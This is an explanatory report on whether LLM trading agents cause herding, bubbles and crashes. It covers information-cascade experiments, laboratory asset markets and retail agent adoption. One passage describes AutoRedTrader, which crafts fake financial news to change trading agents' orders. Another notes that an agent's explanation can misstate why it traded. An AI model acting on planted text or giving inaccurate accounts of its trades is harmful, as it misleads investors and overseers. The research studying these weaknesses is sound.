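# AI trading agents and market stability: herding, bubbles and crashes

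## What herding, bubbles and fragility mean, and where AI agents trade now

An AI trading agent is a program that uses an AI model to decide what to buy and sell in a financial market. Programs have traded shares, currencies and futures for decades, but more recently developers have started using large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, to make these decisions. An LLM trading agent reads prices, company accounts and news, reasons about them in text, and places an order or recommends one. Economists and regulators want to know whether many such agents trading in the same market copy one another, whether they push prices far from what assets are worth, and whether they make the market break more easily.

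### Orders, price impact and liquidity

A stock exchange keeps a list of standing offers, called the order book. Suppose buyers of a share have posted offers for 200 shares at $59.90, 300 at $59.80 and 500 at $59.50. Someone who sells 100 shares gets $59.90 each, and the best offer stays at $59.90. Someone who sells 1,000 uses up all three offers, gets an average of $59.67 a share, and leaves only offers below $59.50 for the next seller.

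Price impact is how far an order of a given size moves the price. Liquidity is the market's capacity to absorb orders without a large price move, and it can disappear quickly. Suppose a trader sells 1,000 shares when there are buy orders for 1,000. If buyers cancel orders for half of those shares, the sale uses up the remaining orders after 500 shares, and the other 500 go for whatever the next buyer will pay. Buyers tend to cancel when prices are already falling fast.

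Ten people who each sell 100 shares at the same moment have the same effect as one person who sells 1,000, because the price responds to the imbalance between buying and selling. That imbalance depends a great deal on whether traders decide independently. If 100 traders each buy or sell 100 shares on the toss of a coin, most of their orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance is about 10 orders (the square root of 100). If each trader instead sells with a probability of 80%, on average 80 sell and 20 buy, an imbalance of 60 orders. With 10,000 traders, the imbalance is about 100 orders in the first case and 6,000 in the second. Much of the worry about AI agents that decide alike is that they could create these larger imbalances.

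### Fundamental value and bubbles

Fundamental value is what an asset is worth on the income it is expected to pay, discounted at the interest rate. Take an asset that pays $3 at the end of every period, forever, when a bank account pays 5% a period. The first payment is worth 3/1.05 = $2.86 today, the next 3/1.05² = $2.72, and so on. The whole series adds up to

3 / 0.05 = 60.

Keeping $60 in the bank also earns $3 a period, so an investor has no reason to prefer the asset to the bank at a price of $60.

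Prices can leave $60 without anyone making a mistake in arithmetic. A buyer receives next period's dividend and can then resell, so the price today depends on the price people expect tomorrow:

price today = (expected price tomorrow + 3) / 1.05.

A bubble is a sustained rise of the price far above fundamental value, usually followed by a crash. If everyone expects a price of 60, the fundamental value, the price today is 60. If they expect 81, the price today is 80, a third above fundamental value, and buyers earn their 5% as long as the price does reach 81. It will reach 81 only if people then expect 82.05. The gap above 60 therefore has to keep growing, from 20 to 21 to 22.05, and once buyers stop expecting the next rise, nothing keeps the price above 60.

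In this equation, trend-followers and fundamentalists can push the price in opposite directions. A trend-follower who has watched the price go from 78 to 80 expects 82, while a fundamentalist expects it to return to 60. If the two groups carry equal weight, the average forecast is 71 and the price drops to about 70.5. If the fundamentalists leave, the price keeps rising. Much of the research on LLM traders therefore tests which of the two a given model resembles.

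In real markets nobody knows future dividends, so people can argue for years about whether a price is a bubble. In a laboratory market the experimenter sets the dividend and the interest rate, so the fundamental value is known exactly. This is a large part of why researchers study AI traders in laboratories, and also why their results need care when applied to a real exchange.

### Herding and correlated trading

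Herding means setting aside one's own information to follow what others do. For example, an agent might conclude from a company's accounts that its shares are overpriced, but buy them anyway because most other traders are buying.

Two hundred agents that never see one another's trades could all sell within a minute because their shared news feed reports a failed drug trial. This is correlated trading, which means trading in the same direction at the same time for any reason, including shared data or shared models.

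Herding and correlated trading can both be reasonable. Other buyers may know something, and if the drug did fail, the price should fall. But herding hides information, because anyone who watches the copying agent buy learns nothing about the doubts it had. Correlated trading creates an imbalance between buy and sell orders, and any error the traders share goes into the price uncorrected. The two problems also need different remedies, since concealing other traders' orders would stop an agent from copying them but would not affect the two hundred agents that read the same headline.

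Correlated trading and herding can both appear as a wave of selling on a price chart, and public debate often conflates them. Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions in June 2026 that covered both "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents.

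### What "stable" can mean

People who call a market stable may mean that its price is close to fundamental value, moves little from day to day, or never falls very far. A market can pass one of these tests and fail another. Here are three invented markets for the asset worth 60, each over 250 trading days.

| Price over the year | Average distance from 60 | Average daily move | Worst fall |
|---|---|---|---|
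| Stays at 90 | 30 | 0 | none |
| Alternates daily between 57 and 63 | 3 | 6 | 9.5% |
| Stays at 60 except for one day at 45 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 25% |

The market at 90 is calm but badly overpriced, and a return to 60 would cost its holders a third of their money. The alternating market keeps moving, but its price stays roughly right. The last market looks excellent on any average, yet it has by far the worst day. Something like it happened in the flash crash of 2010, which briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars, according to Wang and Saxena.

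Fragility relates to the worst fall. A market is fragile when a modest shock can set off a large drop, because liquidity is thin or because many traders will sell for the same reason at the same time. The last market in the table may have been fragile all year, but its prices before the bad day would not have shown it. A study that finds AI agents reduce daily volatility therefore doesn't show how they affect the risk of crashes.

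### Rules, trial and error, and language models

Automated traders come in roughly three kinds. A fixed-rule program follows instructions a person wrote, such as selling a tenth of the position whenever the price drops 2% in an hour. A reinforcement-learning trader learns by trial and error. It places orders, usually in a simulation at first, receives a reward such as profit, and shifts toward the actions that brought higher rewards. Nobody writes its strategy, and its builders may have trouble describing it. An LLM agent applies what its model learned from a vast amount of text, including much about investing, to the news and prices it receives.

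The three often work side by side. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, describes trading desks in which predictable, very fast engines handle execution and market-making (continuously posting offers to buy and sell), adaptive systems that include reinforcement learning tune the routing and timing of orders, and LLM-based agents assist the human trader. The boundaries between them also blur, because developers now use reinforcement learning to tune language models directly on trading rewards. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the generations differ more in how much they automate than in how sophisticated their models are. Older systems automated one rule or one prediction, while agents can handle every step from gathering information to placing the order.

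LLM agents are hard to supervise under existing rules for trading algorithms. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, point out that these rules assume that someone wrote the logic down, that the firm's own books hold the system's state, and that a tested version behaves the same way given the same inputs. LLM agents break all three assumptions. An agent's explanation can misstate why it traded, beliefs stored in its memory shape later orders, and identical inputs can lead to different decisions. The vendor may also update the model after the firm has tested it.

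This unpredictability only partly protects against everyone selling at once. An agent that sells in eight runs out of ten is unpredictable in any single run, but a thousand copies of it will produce about 800 sales.

### How much real money LLM agents trade

The clearest public numbers on AI trading agents come from Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors. In May 2026 it let customers connect their own AI agents to its trading system through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside software. Robinhood (2026) reported that customers had opened more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by 29 September. That day it also announced agents built into its app, which need no technical skill to set up. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential audience at all of its roughly 29 million customers.

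Robinhood says agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts described this as agents "transacting," but a tool use can be as small as looking up a price, so the number of actual trades is presumably far lower.

AI agents handle little of the money on Robinhood so far. On the company's third-quarter earnings call in late October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said agentic accounts held over $250 million, out of nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the call. The agentic share (the fraction of market wealth or orders that AI agents handle) was therefore about 0.06% of the broker's assets. The average agentic account held roughly $1,700, or less if many more customers had signed up since September. Agents' share of orders could be much larger than their share of assets, because an agent can trade the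 same money many times in a day. Tenev also said that use and trading were accelerating.

Many of these agents are also not very autonomous. Each can access only the money in its own dedicated account, and customers must approve every trade unless they turn that setting off. Robinhood has also announced Loops, a feature that will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock and that makes most sense with approvals off.

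The small number of models behind the accounts matters more for market stability. In the demonstration Roberts saw, a user could choose from two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and one Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. Luna is free until the end of the year, so many newcomers will probably use it with the same default market data. Roberts worries about agents conferring and then moving en masse, but agents that share a model and data could move together without conferring.

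Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among the other firms that let users connect their own agents. Wang and Saxena name RockAlpha and Composer as products in which LLM agents already manage real money. They add that builders copy a few published designs, the most popular of which has over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Large institutions are more cautious. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported in November that professional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in that conclusion, and some of their bosses sound less sure. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, also from the trade publication Risk.net, one decision-maker wonders about replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. Still,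 broader reporting supports the traders for now. Nearly half the firms in a survey covered by Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, have generative AI in production, but there are few signs that it trades unsupervised. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that the three hedge fund managers are using AI more in research and operations while warning against relying on it too much.

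Having a human make the final decision only partly protects against correlated trading. If analysts at fifty funds ask the same model to summarise the same earnings report, they may all reach the same view and sell on the same morning, even though no AI agent placed an order.

### Two opposed hypotheses

Few LLM agents trade real money in late 2026, but their number is growing quickly and they rely on a handful of models. There are two competing views of what would happen if they became a large share of the market.

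One view is that better reasoning corrects mispricing. An agent that can work out that an asset is worth 60 will sell at 80 and buy at 45, and each trade pushes the price back toward 60. More capable models should estimate the value correctly more often and be less easily misled by rumours or rising prices. (Capability here means general performance on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, not trading profit.) On this view, more agents and better agents both help keep prices close to value. But a trader who believes the price will go from 80 to 81 has a reason to buy at 80, whatever the asset is worth, so good reasoning leads an agent to trade toward 60 only if it also expects other traders to do so.

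The other answer is that agents that reason alike make the same mistakes at the same time. Models that are trained on much the same text, share a design and read the same feeds may misjudge the same news in the same direction. Their orders then arrive together, and their errors add up, whereas the errors of a varied crowd would partly cancel. Gong makes a related argument that the systemic effects of AI in finance depend less on the models' intelligence than on how agent designs are distributed, coupled and governed.

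Both hypotheses could be true. Each new generation of models could bring the price closer to its fundamental value of 60 on most days, while more of the remaining errors are shared by every model. The average distance from 60 would then shrink, but the worst fall would be larger.

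## Do AI agents copy other traders? The herding experiments

An agent can learn from seeing other traders buy, because they may know things it doesn't. Copying them is sometimes the best decision, even for a trader who reasons perfectly. Economists used models in the 1990s to work out when this is the case, and researchers now test LLMs in experiments based on those models.

### How an information cascade starts

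Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, and traders decide one after another whether to buy or sell it at a fixed price of 50. Each trader has a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time. Each trader also sees what earlier traders did, but not the signals those traders received.

The first trader has only a signal to go on, and follows it. If the second trader buys as well, the third can infer that both probably had good signals. Now suppose the third trader's own signal is bad. Each good signal multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 0.7/0.3, and the bad signal multiplies them by 0.3/0.7. The odds are therefore

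(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.7/0.3,

which is a 70% chance that the asset is worth 100. The third trader should buy despite the bad signal.

The fourth trader can work out that the third would have bought with either signal, so the third purchase carries no information. The fourth trader therefore faces the same two informative purchases and should also buy, as should everyone who comes later. This is an information cascade. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) states the general rule that a rational trader follows a private signal only while it outweighs the public evidence, and that once a cascade starts, further purchases add nothing to the public evidence.

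The first two traders both have correct signals 49% of the time and both have wrong ones 9% of the time. Otherwise, assuming that a trader whose evidence is evenly balanced follows the private signal, their trades cancel out and the process starts again. The crowd therefore ends up on the wrong side in 0.09/0.58, or about 16%, of cases. That is better than the 30% error rate of a trader acting alone, but much worse than if the traders shared their signals, since the majority of 100 signals is almost never wrong.

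People copy less than they should under this theory. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) describes Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-study of such experiments, which found that participants followed their own information more often than was good for them.

### Why a moving price usually removes the reason to copy

That example depends heavily on the price staying fixed at 50. In a real market, purchases push the price up, so the third trader has to pay more than the first.

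Avery and Zemsky built this into a 1998 model in which a market maker sets the price equal to the asset's expected value, given all the trades so far. The price is 70 after one purchase and 84.5 after two. As before, a third trader with a bad signal thinks the asset is worth 70, but should now sell because the price is 84.5. A third trader with a good signal thinks it is worth 92.7 and should buy. Because the price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, traders always follow their private signals, and no cascade starts.

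Copying becomes worthwhile again if the price moves too little. In Avery and Zemsky's model, this happens when the market maker doesn't know whether there is any news at all, as with a takeover bid that only some traders have heard about. Suppose the market maker thinks there is a 15% chance that something has happened to the asset, and that otherwise it is worth 50 and people are trading at random. The market maker then attributes two purchases mostly to chance and raises the price only to 57.9. A trader who has a signal knows that something did happen and that 95% of the other traders have signals too. Even with a bad signal, this trader values the asset at 68.6 after two purchases, so buying at 57.9 is correct.

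This kind of herd ends by itself. Informed traders learn nothing from further purchases, so one with a bad signal still values the asset at 68.6. But the market maker keeps raising the price, to 61.8, 65.5 and then 69.0. After the fifth purchase, the price is above that valuation, so a trader with a bad signal should sell again. By then the price has risen 11 points on three purchases that contained no information.

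### Thirty-two professionals in a laboratory

Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, tested this model on 32 employees of financial institutions in London. The participants traded in groups of eight. In every round, each of them stated what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. A computer then picked one person, drew that person's signal and carried out the matching decision. Everyone saw the trade and the new price.

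In real market data, someone who buys on a good signal looks the same as someone who buys because others did. Asking participants what they would do with each signal separates the two cases, because a participant who would buy with either one is clearly ignoring the signal.

The professionals traded in two kinds of market. In one, everybody knew there was news, so herding was never profitable. In the other, the market maker put the chance of news at only 15%, so herding was sometimes profitable. Cipriani and Guarino report that the professionals seldom herded when news was certain, although some traded against the crowd, which the theory cannot explain. When news was uncertain, they herded more, though still less than the theory predicts.

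### The same experiment with LLMs

Hansen and Lee (2025), both of the Federal Reserve System, replaced the professionals with LLMs in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. Their current draft, Hansen and Lee (2026), covers four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played all the traders in its own run of the experiment. The agents got instructions close to those given to the human participants, and in each round they saw the price, the past trades, and their own earlier decisions and reasons.

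The table shows how often each group made each kind of decision. The LLM figures are averages over the four models.

| Decision | Professionals, certain news | LLMs, certain news | Professionals, uncertain news | LLMs, uncertain news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, stay out on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
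| Make the same trade with either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Stay out with either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The LLMs never followed the crowd in either market. When they made the same trade whichever signal they received, they always traded against the majority. Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals herded in 4.9% of decisions and traded against the crowd in 8.9% when the news was certain, compared with 6.2% and 2.4% when it was uncertain. They had to simulate these figures because the 2009 paper doesn't give enough detail to calculate them. The 2.4% is somewhat too high, since Cipriani and Guarino say that nobody traded against the crowd when the news was uncertain.

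Hansen and Lee conclude that AI-powered trading could lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding. The averages combine very different results from individual models, though. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its own signal in 97.7% of decisions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 71.0%, Nova Pro in 38.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37.1%.

### Did the models resist the crowd or overlook it?

The agents also had to explain each decision, and their explanations make the result look less impressive. In one round with uncertain news, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 61.77. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 with a good signal (a 70% chance of 100) and 30 with a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. It left out the earlier trades. With those included, the asset was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, both above the price,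 so the right decision was to buy regardless of the signal.

This shortcut, which always values the asset at either 70 or 30, can account for most of the pattern in the table. An agent that didn't know other traders existed would have produced much the same numbers. When the news is uncertain, the price rises above 70 only once purchases outnumber sales by six, which is unlikely in eight rounds. While the price stays between 30 and 70, an agent using the shortcut buys on good signals and sells on bad ones, so it looks independent. When the news is certain, a single purchase takes the price to 70. An agent with a good signal then expects no gain from buying and stays out. After two purchases the price is 84.5, and the agent sells with either signal, against the crowd.

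Hansen and Lee checked this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify all the explanations. In about 63% of them, the model calculated the asset's value from the signal alone. Only 17% mentioned past trades or the market trend when the news was certain, and only 9.5% when it was uncertain. Unlike the other models, Llama 3 seldom did this calculation and referred to the market more often. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but here they match the decisions closely.

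In a third version of the experiment, Hansen and Lee held the price at 50, as in the simple cascade above. Copying was the right decision in about 38% of cases, but the models still followed their own signals 99.7% of the time. This suggests that the models failed to consider the other trades, rather than considering them and deciding not to copy. An agent like this won't join a herd, but it also won't learn from other people's trades.

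The models' independence also depended on the colours used to label the signals. The original experiment used white for good signals and blue for bad ones. Switching to green for good and red for bad changed little. When Hansen and Lee made red good and green bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 98.5% to 50.8% in the market with uncertain news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards. Llama 3 interpreted the colours correctly but still responded optimistically to green signals, and sometimes followed the herd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, was unaffected.

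### What happened when the prompt mentioned profit

Hansen and Lee tried several ways to make the agents give more weight to money. They told agents to act as professional traders who maximise their firms' profits, and they raised the value of the experimental currency to a million pounds a unit. Neither change made much difference, and almost no herding appeared.

The agents did improve when Hansen and Lee told them explicitly when it was best to follow the herd and buy (or sell) regardless of the signal. In this version, which they call "optimal AI", agents facing uncertain news herded in 47.4% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experimental currency.

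Hansen and Lee read the missed opportunities as a sign that LLMs are averse to herding even when they know it is best. The results for individual models suggest a simpler explanation, that three of them followed the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 made the same trade with either signal in 87.5% of decisions, exactly as often as the prompt recommended it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 62.9% of decisions, and the prompt recommended it in 63.6%. Nova Pro never did, which pulled the average down.

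The recommendations look doubtful. Herding can never be optimal in the first of eight rounds, so a share of 87.5% means the prompt recommended it in every later round. But in the model, a trader with a bad signal should still sell after a single purchase, because the asset is worth 49.2 to that trader and the price is 54.0. Some of the trades the prompt encouraged also went against the crowd or came when purchases and sales were balanced, where the theory gives no reason to ignore a signal. This experiment shows that a firm could instruct LLM agents to herd. It provides little evidence on whether they would discover profitable herding on their own, and the gain in profit may be overstated.

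### Correct for one trader, risky for the market

Economists call herding optimal when following the crowd gives a trader the highest expected profit, and suboptimal when the trader would earn more by acting on their own information. Hansen and Lee's example of suboptimal herding is the 2021 surge in GameStop shares, when small investors bought because others were buying.

Optimal herding can help a market. If depositors rush to withdraw from a bank that really is insolvent, they expose a problem that would otherwise have grown. Herding can also speed up price discovery, since the crowd is usually right. But each trader who copies withholds a private signal from the market, and the traders who profit from copying don't bear the resulting loss. Copying also puts many orders on the same side at once, which uses up liquidity and can force other holders to sell at bad prices.

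Hansen and Lee simulated 1,000 markets of 100 trading rounds each to see how herding affects prices when the news is uncertain. If all traders followed their own signals, the price converged to the true value. If all traders herded whenever it was optimal, the price got there faster in the median market, but the average error never fell to zero because a few markets got stuck in a cascade that began with wrong signals. Simulations based on the decisions of the "optimal AI" agents improved the typical outcome, with three quarters of the markets ending within 0.13 points of the true value. But the worst market was off by 99.99 points, nearly the maximum possible for an asset worth either 0 or 100.

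In simulated markets with the uninstructed LLMs, prices quickly reached the true value, even when half of the traders behaved like the human professionals. These simulations assume that agents keep making the same mix of decisions for 100 rounds, though the experiments lasted 8 rounds, or 20 in one variation. They also leave out debt, loss limits and the other things that make selling spread in practice.

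### Copying analysts' ratings

LLM agents usually read far more than a list of past trades, and they seem much more easily swayed when the text includes someone's opinion. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave 8,868 reports by stock analysts to four commercial and 15 open models and asked each model for its own rating (bullish, neutral or bearish). The reports were about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) long and gave the analyst's rating in the first sentence. They tested three versions: the original report, the report without that first sentence, and the report with a false rating in its place.

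OpenAI's GPT-5.1 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time without the rating and 94.6% with it. Agreement rose from 79.5% to 90.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 84.4% to 98.3% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. High agreement without the rating is to be expected, because the rest of the report still contains the analyst's arguments.

The false ratings are a better test because the rest of the report supported a different rating. GPT-5.1 gave the false rating 33.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 35.9%, GPT-4.1 48.8% and Mistral-7B 60.4%. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because the model would have disagreed with the analyst anyway. But GPT-5.1 disagreed with the analysts on only 12.6% of reports when it saw no rating, so coincidence can explain at most about a third of its matches. Google's small Gemma 7B gave the false rating only 11.5% of the time, which coincidence could explain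 entirely. Larger models weren't reliably less likely to give the false rating.

The models gained nothing from the real ratings either. Hu and Zhao compared every rating with the stock's later return, classing 30% of stocks as bullish, 40% as neutral and 30% as bearish. The analysts were right 33.1% of the time, while always answering "neutral" would have scored 40%. GPT-5.1 scored 33.0% when it saw the analyst's rating and 33.6% when it didn't. When Hu and Zhao also deleted every sentence containing strongly opinionated words, GPT-5.1 scored 34.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.7%. Stock returns are very hard to predict, so we can infer little about the models' general ability from low scores, but the scores do show that the models deferred to opinions that had no predictive value in this sample. Analysts are also optimistic as a group, with 72% of the ratings bullish and only 0.3% bearish,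 so agents that defer to them would lean towards buying.

### Reading opinions and watching trades

So models ignored other traders' purchases when copying them would have been profitable, and copied analysts' worthless opinions. One likely reason is that an opinion already states a conclusion, whereas to learn from a trade, an agent has to work out what the trader probably knew, how many traders know anything, and how much of that knowledge the price already reflects. Hansen and Lee left much of this for the agents to work out. In the market with uncertain news, they told the agents that the market maker would treat most trades as random, but gave no figures.

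*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) fits this explanation. The study gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, one private signal and the decisions of one to three advisers, and told them how accurate each source was. In the investment task, the signal and each adviser were right 70% of the time. When the combined evidence gave one option a 70% chance of being right, as when two advisers both contradicted the private signal, the models chose that option in 85% of cases. When the evidence was stronger, they always did. The models could evidently combine other people's decisions with their own information when the prompt stated how accurate those decisions were.

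The models weighed information less sensibly when it was unreliable. In a legal task where signals and advisers were right only 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers' decisions more than 1.5 times the weight they deserved and their own signal about 0.8 times the weight it deserved. This matters for trading because most trading signals are weak.

LLMs seem to have difficulty inferring what others know from their behaviour in other settings too. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used LLMs to rerun an experiment in which customers judge a product partly by whether earlier, possibly better-informed customers bought it. No model reproduced all the original results, partly because some simulated informed customers bought so erratically that other customers could learn little from their choices.

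Text can also change an agent's trades directly. Ren and colleagues describe AutoRedTrader, a system that writes fake financial news and refines it based on how a trading agent reacts. Of its fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. When many agents react to the same false headline, the result is correlated trading rather than herding. Song does call correlated trading herding in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, a study of agents that look up the same information. LLM agents can also converge without shared text. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they did so from the start because they had the same prior beliefs.

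### Newer models

The four models Hansen and Lee tested came out in 2024 and early 2025 and are far weaker than those Robinhood's customers can now connect to their accounts. Hansen and Lee still use the same four in their 2026 draft, and they warn that the findings may not hold for later generations.

The closest test of newer models, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), had agents recommend songs instead of trading shares. Each agent picked four titles from a list of 48 unfamiliar songs, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents decided independently, while others saw how many recommendations each song had already received. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with nearly 13,000 agents per model.

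Seeing the counts moved every model away from its independent choices. When the list ranked songs by popularity, the models strayed on average about four times as far as the people in a 2006 music-download experiment. More capable models strayed less, with a correlation of −0.85 between a model's benchmark score and its distance from its independent choices. GPT-5 was close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B strayed more than eight times as far. In all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did.

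In 15 of the 16 human groups, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. The LLMs showed no such improvement on average when the list ranked songs by popularity. The comparison is rough because the people listened to real bands while the LLMs read lyrics.

The songs in this experiment didn't get more expensive as they became popular, so there was no moving price, which normally stops a cascade. Nobody earned anything for choosing well, and there was no correct answer to find. The experiment still shows that LLM agents can follow a crowd without anyone stating an opinion, at least when popularity is an easily visible number. Trading apps often display such numbers in lists of the most-bought shares.

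Hashemi and colleagues' results suggest that better models will herd less, but market theory gives a reason to expect more herding in some cases. The older models in Hansen and Lee's experiment avoided herding because they didn't learn from other people's trades. A more capable agent might learn from those trades correctly. It would then stop trading against the crowd when the news is certain, which would make prices more accurate. When the news is uncertain, it would copy other traders whenever copying is profitable, and occasionally the whole market would follow two wrong signals.

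## Price bubbles when every trader runs on the same model

Bubbles need resale, which the herding experiments did not allow. The asset in those experiments paid 100 or 0 at the end, so traders had no reason to buy it at a price that looked too high. Economists have two standard laboratory markets that allow resale, and since 2025 researchers have run both with LLMs in place of people. In the simplest version, every trader is a copy of the same model.

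### A market where agents trade shares

Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988) gave people cash and shares and let them trade with one another for a fixed number of periods. Each share paid a small random dividend after every period, and everyone knew the odds. The participants could work out what a share was worth, but prices still rose far above that value and then crashed.

In the original design, a share lost value over time because fewer dividends remained. The LLM studies use a version in which the value stays constant. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% a round, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability (0.7 on average), and the organisers buy back every share for 14 after the last round. In the last round, a share bought for 14 returns 14.7 on average, the same as 14 held in cash. A share is therefore worth 14 in that round and,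 by the same reasoning, in every earlier round.

In each round, the traders submit orders at prices they choose, and a computer finds the single price at which the most shares change hands. Nobody can borrow money or sell shares they don't own, but the traders have plenty of cash to drive up prices in a bubble. Together, the twenty traders start with 2,000 units of cash and 80 shares worth 1,120, and the cash grows every round.

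### A market where agents only forecast

Hommes and colleagues (2008) removed the trading. Six participants act as advisers to pension funds, and their only job is to forecast the price. A computer does the buying, and a higher forecast means more demand. The price comes from the formula in the first section:

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05.

The fundamental value is again 60. The participants don't know the formula, but they know the interest rate and the average dividend, so they can calculate this value. They forecast the next period's price before seeing the current one, so each forecast is two periods ahead of the last price they know.

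Each forecast earns up to 1,300 points. The reward falls with the square of the error and reaches zero when the error is 7 or more. Participants therefore earn more by agreeing with each other, whatever the asset is worth. If all six keep forecasting 70, the price is 73/1.05 = 69.5, so each forecast is off by 0.5 and earns 1,294 points. If one participant switches to 60, the asset's actual value, while the other five stay at 70, the price is 67.9. The participant who switched earns nothing, and the other five earn about 1,187 points each.

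The formula pulls the price towards 60, but only weakly, closing just under 5% of the gap between the average forecast and 60. Whether a bubble forms depends on how strongly the participants extrapolate. Suppose the last two prices were 62 and 64. Participants who expect the rise of 2 to repeat in each of the next two periods will forecast 68, which makes the price 67.6. If they keep using this rule, the price goes to 74, 86, 107, 145, 214, 337, 558 and then 955, the highest possible price because the software rejects forecasts above 1,000. Once the price stops rising, the participants have no rise to extrapolate, so the 5% pull starts to lower the price. They then extrapolate the fall, and five periods after the peak the price is close to zero.

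When participants add the last rise only once, the price rises slowly to 68.7 and then drifts back towards 60. The dividing line is 1.05 times the last rise, so a fairly small difference in forecasting habits separates a calm market from a fifteenfold price increase.

### Six older models against 342 people

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran the share market with six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-2, Mistral Large, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In each market, 20 copies of one model traded for 30 rounds, and each model played three markets. For comparison, 342 people played 19 markets under nearly identical conditions.

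Human traders produced large bubbles, with an average price of 31.3, more than twice the value of 14, and a high of 102. The average price was 14.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14.9 for GPT-4o. Henning and colleagues measure mispricing as the average squared gap between each round's price and 14. On this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.54, GPT-4o 0.79, Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.1, Mistral Large 5.7, Grok-2 17.3 and GPT-3.5 26.4. The average price in the human markets scored 429.8.

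Some models did behave a little like people. Grok-2's price rose and then crashed. Mistral Large produced a smaller boom, and its price fell below 14 at the end. GPT-3.5's price climbed and never came back down. Its score of 26.4 looks too high, because the paper also reports an average price of 16.5 and a maximum of 20 for this model, which imply a score of about 7. Gemini 1.5 Pro's price instead fell as low as 7 before recovering.

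Henning and colleagues conclude that LLMs are close to "textbook-rational" traders with only a muted tendency towards bubbles. That was a reasonable reading of the six models they tested, but it did not hold up well when other researchers used more models and slightly different instructions.

### Fourteen models and a much wider spread

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested 14 models in nearly the same market. Each run again had 20 copies of one model, the same cash, shares and dividends, and a share value of 14, but lasted only 20 rounds. The instructions told each agent that it was a rational, profit-maximising trader and that a share was always worth exactly 14.

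The table gives their mispricing scores and the square root of each score, which is roughly the typical gap between the price and 14.

| Model | Squared mispricing | Typical gap from 14 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Cogito v2 (preview) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Grok 3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
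| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 106.0 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 10.7 |

Even the worst of these is well below the human score of 429.8. But a typical gap of 10 on an asset worth 14 is serious mispricing, especially when the instructions state the correct value.

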